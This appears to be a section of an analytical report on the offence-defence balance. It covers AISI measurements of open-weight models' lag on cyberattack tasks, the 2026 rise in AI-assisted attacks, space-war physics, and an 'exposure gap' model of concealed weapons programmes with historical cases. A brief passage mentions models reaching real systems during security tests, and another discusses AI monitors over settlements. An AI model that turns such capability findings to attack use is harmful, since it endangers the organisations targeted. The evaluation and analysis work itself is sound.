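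AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two leading Chinese models in July 2026 to estimate how far they lag behind closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and called it "preparation time" for defenders.

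The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not among the best even then, so its lag on long attacks was probably longer than 4 to 7 months. But AISI estimated that a full run cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models. An attacker who does not need the best model could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model.

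A model can be fewer months behind the leading model than before, yet further behind in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader can. If the doubling time falls to four months, a model only six months behind can complete tasks about a third as long.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the jump the best closed models had made in April. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks.

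In December Haigh put the lag at 4 to 6 months and expected open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. A few months is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, and probably enough for a well-run company that installs patches within days, but it is far too short to replace old systems that nobody can patch. The NCSC wants organisations to take those systems offline.

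### Patches and attacks in 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reported that by 22 September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This would be consistent with defenders having made good use of a head start, but also with attackers not yet having learned to use the new tools, or having broken in and waiting to act.

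Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers took freely available software that security testers had built for legitimate work and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October.

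The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* gives examples such as leaked passwords, unchanged default passwords and badly configured systems. The models from four companies that reached real systems during security tests that summer had mostly used similarly basic methods.

Patches do not fix leaked passwords, so the summer's record patching did little to prevent attacks that use them. Project Glasswing gave software companies time to prepare for attackers who find new flaws, but the attacks that increased did not require new flaws. The head start may still have prevented other attacks. To find out, researchers would need to know how many of the repaired flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used.

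A rise in AI-assisted attacks does not imply an equal rise in attacks overall, since some criminals may have switched to AI without attacking more often. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* gives the NCSC's count for the year to August 2026, just before the rise. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

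Security companies have published more dramatic figures, which are harder to check. Infrawatch counted 8,105 computers running the new attack tools, but some may belong to legitimate testers. DreamGroup described a largely automated campaign that hijacked 85 accounts of government employees in Asia within about four days. Both companies sell security services and benefit from public alarm.

The automated tools are currently easy to notice because they try so many things. This gives defenders some of the chances to detect an intruder that the AISI ranges did not include. The NCSC warns that later versions may be harder to notice.

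## How distance changes the balance

An attack over the internet takes about the same resources from another continent as from the next street. Armies get weaker as they move away from home, because they have to carry food, fuel and ammunition and guard the route behind them. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate at which they weaken the loss-of-strength gradient.

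In its simplest form, a state with strength a at home has strength a − gs at a distance s, where g is the gradient. A rival with strength b at home is safe from conquest if

b > a − gs

Suppose two rivals have 100 and 60 units of strength at home, and an army loses 2 units for every 100 km it travels. If the rivals are 1,000 km apart, the stronger one arrives with 80 units and can win, but if they are 3,000 km apart, it arrives with 40 and cannot. To match the defender's 60 units at that distance, the attacker would need 120 at home, so distance alone produces a cost ratio of 2:1.

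In 1982 Britain sent a bomber from Ascension Island to attack the airfield on the Falklands, more than 6,000 km away. Getting that one bomber there took a fleet of tanker aircraft, and only one of its 21 bombs hit the runway.

A long-range missile reduces the gradient almost to zero for some purposes. Its warhead is as destructive after 10,000 km as after 1,000, and the longer flight takes about half an hour. Boulding already thought that missiles and nuclear weapons had left even the largest states exposed at home. But a missile cannot occupy a city, and an army would still need ships, ports and supplies to do so. Distance therefore still helps protect a state from conquest, but no longer from bombardment. Computer networks have had a similar effect on theft and sabotage.

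### Earth orbit and beyond

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the physical limits of future technology, argued in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that Earth orbit is dangerous for defenders. Everything there is close together and moves very fast, so he considers lasers, missiles and debris all serious threats. Greater distance makes defenders safer. A missile fired at Mars, for example, would take months to arrive, giving the people there time to move.

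A satellite in low orbit follows a predictable path at nearly 8 km per second and cannot hide. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* nevertheless argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit towards defence. If a network can work without any one of its satellites, an attacker has to destroy a great many to disable it. This protects well against missiles that hit one satellite at a time, but less well against debris or jamming, which can affect many at once. Jamming is also much more widespread. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, a discussion at the American think tank CSIS, a speaker said that nearly every country surveyed had some form of electronic warfare, while fewer had the more escalatory weapons.

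Further out, defenders benefit from the speed of light. An attacker sees a target as it was when the light left it, and a laser beam then takes just as long to get there. If the distance is d and the speed of light is c, the attacker's information is 2d/c old when the beam arrives. Suppose the target changes its speed by 1 metre per second just after the light leaves. Ignoring gravity, the beam will miss by the following distances:

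| Distance between the two sides | Age of the information when the beam arrives | Error in the target's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km (within low Earth orbit) | 0.007 seconds | 7 millimetres |
| 12 light-minutes (roughly Earth to Mars) | 24 minutes | 1.4 km |
| 4.2 light years (the nearest star) | 8.4 years | 265,000 km |
| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 5 million years | 158 billion km |

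Planets cannot dodge, so Sandberg considers anyone living on one very vulnerable. He also sees a trade-off in which attackers with less information need more destructive energy. A narrow beam is enough if the attacker knows exactly where the target is, but otherwise the attacker has to destroy the whole area where it might be. That area grows with the square of the distance, and so does the energy required.

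### A war between galaxies

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is the most detailed attempt to work out the consequences. Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each galaxy has a single civilisation that controls its energy. The two civilisations are about equally strong, and both have developed every technology that known physics allows. He concludes that an attacker would have to use far more energy than a prepared defender.

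He considers three kinds of weapon:

| Weapon | How it aims | Warning | Main cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light beam | From information 5 million years old | None | Energy wasted on empty space |
| Projectile near the speed of light | Steers towards the target as it approaches | Up to hundreds of thousands of years | Energy to accelerate it; the mass is lost |
| Invasion fleet | Chooses where to go on arrival | Thousands of years while it brakes | Fuel for slowing down |

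The beams would come from lasers powered by Dyson spheres, which are hypothetical structures that surround a star and collect its light. Millidge supposes that lasers across the whole galaxy could deliver 10^35 watts to one spot. He assumes that blowing the Earth apart would take 10^32 joules and says the beam would do it in 10 microseconds. Dividing the energy by the power gives a millisecond, a hundred times longer but still too short to make a practical difference to anyone on the planet. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Sandberg, repeats the mistake in a 2026 video about the essay, where he says it would take "a few microseconds".

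The width of the laser is a more serious problem. All beams spread as they travel, and a beam from a narrow source spreads more than one from a wide source. Millidge suggests that sources thousands of kilometres across could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. But he says that a telescope would have to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to pick out a 1 km detail in Andromeda. The same limit applies to focusing light, so a 300 km spot would need a source about 50 million km wide.

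*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, also objects that his lasers are too small. It says the source must be 100 to 1,000 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This requirement is far too strict, because a source that wide could focus on a spot of 1 km or less.

Even the smaller lasers would destroy planets. Lasers 5,000 km across would light up a spot about 3 million km wide, and if together they delivered 10^35 watts, the Earth would absorb enough energy to fly apart in about a minute.

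Moving targets have a much better chance, but they need to change their speed by enough. After a change of 1 metre per second, a habitat in space could be anywhere in an area that light would take days to cross. If the attacker spread its 10^35 watts evenly over that area, the light would still be about 900 times as intense as sunlight on Earth. If the habitat could change its speed by 1 kilometre per second, the area would be a million times larger and the beam would be only about a thousandth as intense as sunlight. The attacker would also be using the power of an entire galaxy against one habitat out of billions.

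### Projectiles and fleets

A projectile can carry its own sensors and steer, so it does not have to rely on old information about its target. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, each kilogram has as much kinetic energy as the explosion of 28 million tonnes of TNT, so the projectile needs no explosives. Millidge imagines attackers launching trillions of projectiles, some of which would split into smaller ones near their targets.

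A defender that sees the launch has a long time to prepare. For a projectile travelling 2.5 million light-years at 0.9c, Millidge and Wiblin both give a warning time of 250,000 years, which is a tenth of the light's travel time. The correct figure is about 278,000 years, because the projectile takes 2.78 million years to arrive and the light takes 2.5 million.

But the attacker would try to hide the launch among its other activity and keep the projectile cold and dark in flight. The defender could respond with telescopes, radar outposts far outside its galaxy and clouds of dust that would make a fast object glow. Millidge thinks the defender would probably win this contest.

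Late detection leaves a defender little time to respond. Suppose a defender first sees a projectile by light that left it when it was one light-hour away, which is further than Jupiter is from the Sun. At 0.9c, the projectile takes 4,000 seconds to cover that distance, and the anonymous critique treats all of this as time to respond. But the light takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender, and by then the projectile has come nine-tenths of the way, so only 400 seconds are left. At 0.99c, only about 36 seconds are left.

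The defender only has to push the projectile off course and damage the equipment that would steer it back, rather than destroy it. A laser could do this by burning material off the projectile's surface. Making it miss by 100 km in 400 seconds would take a sideways speed of 250 metres per second. The critique estimates that giving a million-tonne projectile a tenth of that speed would take about 10^20 joules, and presents this as an objection to Millidge. But accelerating the projectile to 0.9c takes about 10^26 joules. Reaching the full sideways speed would take the defender about 10^21 joules, a hundred-thousandth of the energy the attacker used.

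Projectiles are harder to stop in large numbers. Millidge thinks the lasers around one star might deflect hundreds or thousands a second. At 1,000 a second, they could deflect 400,000 projectiles in 400 seconds but only 36,000 in 36 seconds. Any more than that would get through, as happens when missiles outnumber a warship's interceptors. To benefit from its advantage in energy, the defender therefore needs to detect the attack early or have many lasers within range.

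An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. If its exhaust leaves the engine at a tenth of the speed of light, a fleet travelling at 0.9c needs about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of ship. A fleet travelling at 0.1c needs less than 2 tonnes, but it takes 25 million years to cross 2.5 million light-years. A fleet could save fuel by braking with a magnetic sail that drags against the thin gas between the stars, but the drag would release radiation that defenders could see. They could also see the exhaust of a braking rocket, which would point straight at them.

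The invaders would then face an enemy with all its industry close by, while their own supplies were millions of years away. Millidge expects fleets to be useful only late in a war, when small self-copying machines might slip through damaged defences. Even if attackers could bombard a galaxy with beams and projectiles, the strength they lose with distance would therefore still protect it from conquest.

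### What the defender has to give up

To get these advantages, Millidge's defender has to reorganise its galaxy. It takes the hydrogen out of its stars and distributes it among billions of habitats, which use it for fusion power and change course at random, so an attacker has no concentrated target. It keeps spare factories and sensors in obscure orbits and treats anything near a star as expendable.

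A scattered civilisation that keeps moving uses fuel to travel and gets its energy less efficiently than it could from an intact star. Its widely separated computers also take longer to exchange information, so it cannot build the large, fast minds that a dense civilisation could.

The defender must bear these burdens in peacetime because a beam gives no warning. The defender also cannot rely on seeing the lasers under construction, because peaceful equipment for sending power between stars would look much the same. Jervis described the same problem on a smaller scale, in which offensive and defensive postures look alike.

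If both sides prepare, an attacker would use more resources than it could gain from the ruins, so whoever settles a galaxy first would probably keep it. Millidge makes an exception for attackers whose goal is to destroy the other side, perhaps for ideological reasons. They might bombard a neighbour indefinitely without ever conquering it.

### How much warning distance gives

The amount of warning follows from the distance and the speed of the weapon. Suppose an attacker spends a time T preparing where the defender can see it, and then launches a weapon of speed v over a distance d. The first sign of the preparations reaches the defender after d/c. The weapon arrives after T + d/v. The defender's warning is the difference:

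warning = T + d/v − d/c

If the defender wants to stop the launch, it has to strike before T. It learns of the preparations at d/c, and even a beam fired at that moment takes another d/c to arrive. A counter-strike can therefore arrive in time only if

T > 2d/c

As distance increases, a defender gets more warning before a slower-than-light weapon arrives, but stopping the launch gets harder. For example, suppose an attacker 4.2 light years away prepares for five years and then launches a projectile at 0.9c. The defender can first see the preparations 4.2 years after they begin, so even a counter-strike at the speed of light would arrive after 8.4 years, which is 3.4 years after the launch. But the projectile does not arrive until 9.7 years after the preparations began, so the defender has about five and a half years to get ready.

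Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, a defender could prevent an attack only if the attacker's preparations lasted more than five million years. Retaliation would reach the attacker at least five million years after the first sign of those preparations. Even certain retaliation might not deter an attacker who cares only about the next few thousand years. Millidge still recommends a second-strike capability but expects retaliation to be weaker than the first attack, because the attacker has millions of years to prepare for it.

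If the attacker hides its preparations, as a government might hide a weapons programme on Earth, T drops out of the formula. The defender is left with d/v − d/c, and only if it sees the launch:

| Speed of the weapon | Warning over 4.2 light years | Warning over 2.5 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 38 years | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5c | 4.2 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.9c | 170 days | 278,000 years |
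| 0.99c | 15 days | 25,000 years |
| Light beam | None | None |

Fifteen days might be enough time for a defender whose lasers are already in place, but not for one that still has to build them. At these speeds, going faster also shortens the attacker's warning to the defender by a larger factor than it raises the energy needed. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c takes less than five times as much energy and cuts the warning to an eleventh. Closer to the speed of light, each further tenfold cut in warning takes only about three times as much energy.

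Dust may limit how fast an attacker can make a projectile travel. Sandberg points out that at very high speeds a single grain would hit a spacecraft like a small nuclear explosive. Above some speed, no shield held together by chemical bonds could survive, so a faster projectile is more likely to be destroyed on the way. An attacker could send more projectiles to make up for the losses, but this would make the attack more expensive.

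### Close, weak and unprepared targets

Millidge's conclusion is strongest for distant, equal and well-prepared opponents. He thinks defence has only "a small advantage" between neighbouring stars. Beams would be more dangerous there because the attacker's information would be years old instead of millions of years old, and projectiles would be harder to pick out among the other objects in a galaxy.

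Sandberg doesn't expect safety to increase steadily with distance. War might become difficult as people spread through space, then easier once they learn to travel between stars, and difficult again across a galaxy. As with missiles on Earth, how much protection distance gives depends on the technology for crossing it. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe separates galaxies so quickly that even light from one will never reach another, which makes war between them impossible.

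The anonymous critic objects that Millidge's result is circular because it assumes equal sides. This is partly unfair, since comparing equal investments is a normal way to measure the balance. But a favourable balance does not make the defender safe from a much stronger attacker. If defence takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, an attacker with twenty times the defender's resources can still win.

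Rival civilisations in space might have very unequal technology. The science video channel Kurzgesagt notes that the 250 years from steam engines to supercomputers are only about 0.1 per cent of the time our species has existed. A similar species that evolved slightly earlier could therefore have an enormous technological lead. Two civilisations that had each filled a galaxy might both have reached the limits of technology, as Millidge assumes, but that would not help a civilisation that had only just begun to develop advanced technology.

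Humanity is an extreme case of an unprepared defender, because almost everyone lives on one planet whose position an enemy could calculate millions of years ahead. Wiblin thinks the danger over the next thousand years is low, since nobody has attacked the Earth in the past billion years. The absence of attacks is some evidence against hostile neighbours, though people could only have observed it on a planet that had escaped attack.

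Distance might also offer less protection against harmful information than against physical weapons. Sandberg worries more about computer viruses and persuasive ideas than about explosions, because a message needs very little energy to do harm if its sender knows the recipient well. Millidge leaves such attacks out of his analysis, but guesses that advanced computer systems would favour the defender, since breaking good encryption is much harder than using it. Delay would also limit the sender, who would have to wait millions of years to adapt an attack to the target's response.

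### Hazards that need no aim

All these defences depend on an attacker having to hit something. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about hazards that would spread by themselves and destroy everything they reached. The clearest example is vacuum decay. Some physical theories allow empty space to be stable against small disturbances but not large ones, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. If something pushed one small region into a lower-energy state, a bubble with different physical laws would grow outwards at almost the speed of light.

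Neither random movement nor sensors would help anyone in the bubble's path, because almost no sign of it could arrive before the bubble itself. An experiment might also start the process by accident. Stone also lists strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, and self-replicating machines built to destroy civilisations.

Stone argues that the danger from hazards nobody can contain grows with the number of settled star systems, because each independent civilisation might trigger them. People often recommend settlement as insurance against other hazards, since one asteroid or war could not then kill everyone. Stone's argument resembles Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns technologies that could let a few people devastate civilisation.

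Suppose each of 100 billion settled systems independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting vacuum decay. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent in the first century, 63 per cent within ten centuries and over 99 per cent within fifty. The bubble would take up to about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like the Milky Way, but those in its way would have no warning before it arrived.

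The calculation fails if the chance for each system is zero. Lukas, who wrote one of the main replies, pointed out that experts in a survey Stone relied on gave much lower odds that technology could trigger vacuum decay than that vacuum decay was possible at all. Stone answered that one expert had argued convincingly that sufficiently advanced technology could cause anything the laws of physics permit. Lukas replied that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kg, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kg. This is a good reply to the general principle, but it doesn't settle whether technology could trigger vacuum decay.

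Lukas also doubts that self-replicating machines belong on the list, because an advanced civilisation could watch for them and destroy the weapons they built before there were too many. He put the probability that war in space favours offence below 50 per cent, mainly because targets can move unpredictably. In 2025 Stone thought offence would always win at the limits of technology. In a 2026 follow-up, Stone expected fundamental physics to favour defence, but still thought some hazard might be able to destroy a galactic civilisation, with a probability that varied from day to day between 20 and 70 per cent.

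The calculation also assumes that settlements act independently. Lukas expects very capable AI to exist before people settle other stars, and suggests that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop dangerous experiments. In the follow-up, Stone agreed that settlements with the same values or the same controlling systems would be much less dangerous. If all 100 billion systems reliably refused to run a given experiment, their number would not matter. But monitors strict enough to prevent every dangerous experiment would need great power over the settlers, and a flaw shared by all the monitors could affect every settlement at once.

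Another reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* is that distance could still save some people. If probes leave in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, and the expansion of the universe keeps separating them, a vacuum decay bubble that starts near one may never reach the other. Sandberg calls vacuum decay a local problem for the same reason. Expansion protects only settlements that are far enough apart when the bubble forms. Within a single galaxy, gravity holds the stars together, so expansion would never carry them out of the bubble's reach.

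## How concealed development leaves a target unable to respond

In a war between stars, an attacker that hides its preparations leaves the defender with only the weapon's travel time as warning, and sometimes with none. On Earth, a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, so most of a defender's warning has to come during the years its rival spends building the weapon. A government that hides this work may finish the weapon before its target has begun to respond.

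### What a state can hide

There are several things about a weapon that a state can keep secret, and each secret gets in the way of a different response:

| What the attacker hides | What the target cannot do in time |
|---|---|
| Research on the weapon | Develop a countermeasure |
| The finished weapon | Bargain sensibly, because it does not know what it would face in a war |
| The number of weapons | Match them, because it does not know how many it needs |
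| Their position | Put the right places on alert, or destroy the weapons first |
| The plan to use them | Put its forces on alert at the right time |

States rarely hide everything about a weapon. The nuclear powers, for example, disclose that they have missile submarines and hide only where the submarines are. Their rivals can still bargain with them and work on countermeasures, but cannot easily destroy the submarines in a first strike, so this secrecy can make war less likely. However, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that the United States had more success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles, both during and after the Cold War, than most analysts believe.

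Sometimes a state wants its rivals to overestimate its arsenal. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) describes how the Soviet air force flew its small fleet of M-4 bombers at a 1955 air display in a way that made it look much larger. A rival that believed the display might spend money matching bombers that did not exist.

### The exposure gap

Suppose a weapon takes D years to build and a countermeasure takes C years, and the target detects the programme L years after it starts. The weapon is ready in year D. The countermeasure is ready in year L + C, because the target cannot start work on it before year L. The time in between is the exposure gap:

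exposure gap = L + C − D

or zero if this is negative. D − L is the target's warning time and C is its response time, so the gap is the amount by which the warning falls short. If the weapon takes six years and the countermeasure four:

| Target detects the programme in | Weapon ready in | Countermeasure ready in | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 6 | Year 5 | None |
| Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 6 | None |
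| Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 years |
| Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 years |

Suppose an attacker needs six years to build a weapon and the target needs four years to prepare a response. The target can learn of the programme two years after it starts and still be ready in time, but every further year of secrecy leaves it without a response for another year. Building the weapon faster can have the same effect. If the attacker needed only three years, the target would be without a response for a year even if it learned of the programme on the first day.

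The last row is the worst case only if the target discovers the weapon as soon as it is finished, for instance because the owner has to test it. If the weapon stayed hidden until year 9, the countermeasure would arrive in year 13. The target would be exposed for seven years and unaware of it for the first three.

The formula also assumes that a countermeasure exists. If there is none, early detection does not close the gap, though it may still give the target time to negotiate or to attack the programme. The formula assumes that the target must know what the weapon is before it can prepare the countermeasure, which is not true of a respirator that filters out any germ. Finally, it assumes that the attacker strikes during the gap, but an attacker that fears retaliation or has no quarrel with the target may not.

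Knowing that a programme exists may not be enough to start work on a countermeasure. Mahnken, who heads an American defence think tank, argues that rivals often lack the necessary details even when a government announces a new weapon at the outset. He thinks that without successful spying, they can respond decisively only some time after the weapon enters service, and most likely after they have faced it in battle or captured one. L can therefore be close to D, or larger, even for a weapon that was never secret. He also notes that technological surprise has rarely, if ever, decided a war. To exploit an exposure gap, an attacker needs enough of the weapon, and enough skill in using it, to win before the gap closes.

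### The same sum in computer security

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) uses three similar quantities to study computer break-ins. Protection time is how long the attacker needs to succeed, detection time is how long the defender takes to notice, and reaction time is how long the defender then takes to make the system safe again. These correspond to D, L and C respectively.

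A 2014 hijacking shows how a threat can be detected almost immediately and still meet no response. In February of that year, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight took over the plane and told ground control he had done so. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss fighter escort because the Swiss Air Force did not start work until 8.

In ordinary computer break-ins, detection is usually the slow part. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 malware and hacking incidents for which a public database gave an exact discovery time. Discovery took an average of 198 days, though about a third of the victims found out within 60. Only five cases had an exact time for the theft of data, which ranged from two days to two months. In the four that also had an exact discovery time, the victim noticed only after the data had been taken, so even an instant reaction would have been too late to prevent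 the theft. The sample is tiny, and it leaves out break-ins that nobody has discovered or made public.

### Finding a hidden nuclear programme

Nuclear weapons have been relatively hard to build in secret because of the material they need. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enriching uranium or extracting plutonium produces detectable emissions or needs large plants, whereas turning the material into a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, but they can still miss a great deal, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

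Allison and Herzog discuss three strategies for getting nuclear weapons, which they take from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state can hide its programme, which raises L. It can sprint, working openly and as fast as possible, which lowers D. Or it can hedge, doing much of the work legally as part of a civilian nuclear programme and putting off the decision to build a weapon. The remaining work may take so little time that rivals have little warning, even though they have watched the civilian programme for years.

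Allison and Herzog expect hiding to become easier. Companies are developing AI, 3D printing and simulation software for commercial reasons, and these may reduce the number of experts and conspicuous factories a weapons programme needs. Detection has tended to improve in jumps, after a crisis exposed its failures. They compare the two with an index, the ability to hide minus the ability to detect, which starts at 20 − 50 = −30. Because they chose these values to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead today, the index cannot show when, or whether, hiding will overtake detection. They present it as an aid to thinking about policy, not a forecast.

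They also discuss an objection from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, that states may struggle to use new technologies in their nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it. This may be true of design work, but it is less convincing for enrichment, where a state still has to obtain the uranium and run thousands of machines without anyone noticing.

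### Secret weapons cannot deter

Most weapons, such as tanks, still work after the enemy learns of them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast these with clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an adversary knows how they work. One example is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch through cyberattacks and electronic interference. North Korea's engineers could repair the weaknesses if they knew which ones these attacks exploited.

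A hidden capability keeps its effect in war only if it stays secret, but while it is secret it cannot deter anyone or win concessions. The film *Dr. Strangelove* satirises this problem by having the Soviet Union build a machine that will automatically destroy the world after a nuclear attack, but not tell the Americans in time. Mahnken points out that the real Soviet Union built a less extreme version, called Perimetr, and kept it secret for some time.

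Secrecy can also cause a war that neither side would choose if both had the same information. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it, whoever wins. The target thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it expects to get 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting and refuses any smaller share. But the attacker has a secret weapon that cuts the target's chance to 20 per cent. The attacker expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it will not offer the target more than 30, and the two sides fight. If the target had known about the weapon, it would have expected only 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting, and giving it a share worth between 10 and 30 would have left both sides better off than a war.

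The attacker cannot easily solve this by announcing the weapon. The target may think the attacker is bluffing, and if the attacker demonstrates the weapon to prove its claim, the target may learn enough to build a countermeasure.

### When to reveal one

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states should nevertheless sometimes reveal such capabilities, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the rival could respond. A state with several ways of finding its rival's submarines can still find them if it loses one of those ways. The rival's ability to respond is similar to C in the formula for the exposure gap. If the rival would need ten years to fix the weakness, the state can reveal its capability and still exploit the weakness for much of that time. If the rival needs only a week to install a software update, the attack will stop working soon after the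 state reveals it.

The case for secrecy is clearest when a capability is unique and the rival could easily counter it. East German intelligence believed that in the early 1980s the United States had developed such a capability, called CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet military command. A capability that is one of several and hard to counter is the clearest candidate for revealing. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had happened. The Soviet air defence forces learned from this that the Americans were listening. But new procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and Green and Long suggest that those forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

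The value of revealing a hidden capability also depends on timing. In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long says that in a major war a state will simply use what it has. In a crisis, it could reveal a capability to make its rival back down, but the rival could then fix the weakness and raise the dispute again two years later. He thinks revealing works best in a long peacetime rivalry, because it can influence what the other side decides to build.

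The main evidence is a case study of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States tracked them well and kept this ability very secret, because it had few other ways of getting such good warning of a major war and expected the Soviet navy to be able to counter the tracking. Then John Walker, an American naval officer who sold secrets to Moscow, and his accomplices revealed the capability. The Soviet Union developed longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay close to home, protected by its own ships and aircraft. The United States took years to recover part of its ability to track them.

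By the 1980s, American officials were confident that the Soviet Union would have great difficulty building quiet submarines even if it knew how vulnerable it was. Admirals began to speak openly, including to Congress, about tracking Soviet submarines. Long says the aim was to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win that competition, and he judges the effort fairly effective.

The two periods fit the theory well, but they come from a single rivalry, and Green and Long had to judge for themselves how unique the capability was and how well Moscow could respond. American confidence may also have been too high, because the Soviet navy began introducing the much quieter Akula class of attack submarines in the mid-1980s. The most important disclosure was unintended, and Long concedes that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to include a state's ability to keep its secrets in the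 theory.

*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between Green and Long and two critics, discusses the risk that a technology will spread. A rival may copy a new capability instead of countering it, and so may states outside the original rivalry. A state may be able to tolerate losing one of several ways to track submarines, but showing other countries how to track them could endanger its own. It therefore also has to consider who could copy the capability and whether it is vulnerable to that capability itself.

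A state that reveals a weapon to deter rivals may also help them counter it. It may be able to avoid part of this trade-off by revealing what the weapon does but not how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a navy that shows it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the details of its missiles and sensors secret. Green and Long think the United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft were effective while apparently feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. The deception may have helped, but stealth was also hard to counter.

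### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop drugs and vaccines for civilian use. Its institutes employed tens of thousands of people and were too large to hide, so the government concealed their purpose.

The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

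Diplomats responded fairly quickly. Britain and the United States privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. But foreign inspectors never gained access to the main military laboratories.

Medical protection took much longer. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described the production of smallpox virus by the tonne. Routine vaccination had ended around the world by then, so most young people had no immunity. The United States did not order enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population until late 2001, and did so because of terrorism. Scientists had known how to make such a vaccine for generations, so the country spent most of those nine years deciding to act. C in the formula has to include the time taken to decide as well as the time for research and production.

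The West may have been vulnerable to some of these weapons for more than a decade, but the Soviet Union never used them against it. The threat of nuclear retaliation is a likely reason, though that threat would not have protected anyone from another accident like the one in Sverdlovsk.

### The Syrian reactor

Around 2001 Syria began building a nuclear reactor near the Euphrates with North Korean help. It resembled a North Korean reactor that produces plutonium for weapons. Satellites could photograph the site, but extra walls and a false roof hid the reactor's distinctive shape. Syria also placed no visible air defences around the building, because they would have drawn attention to it.

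Israel had suspicions but lacked proof until early 2007, when its intelligence service obtained photographs from inside the building, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor about six months later, on 6 September. American officials thought it had been almost ready to operate. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, though Syria denied it.

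Syria had kept its project secret for about six years, and it was still far from having a finished weapon. It would have had to run the reactor for months, extract the plutonium and build a bomb, and nobody has publicly identified a plant for the extraction. Any exposure gap was therefore still some time away. But Israel had an earlier deadline, the start of the reactor, because bombing it in operation could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. A target's time to respond effectively may run out well before the weapon is ready.

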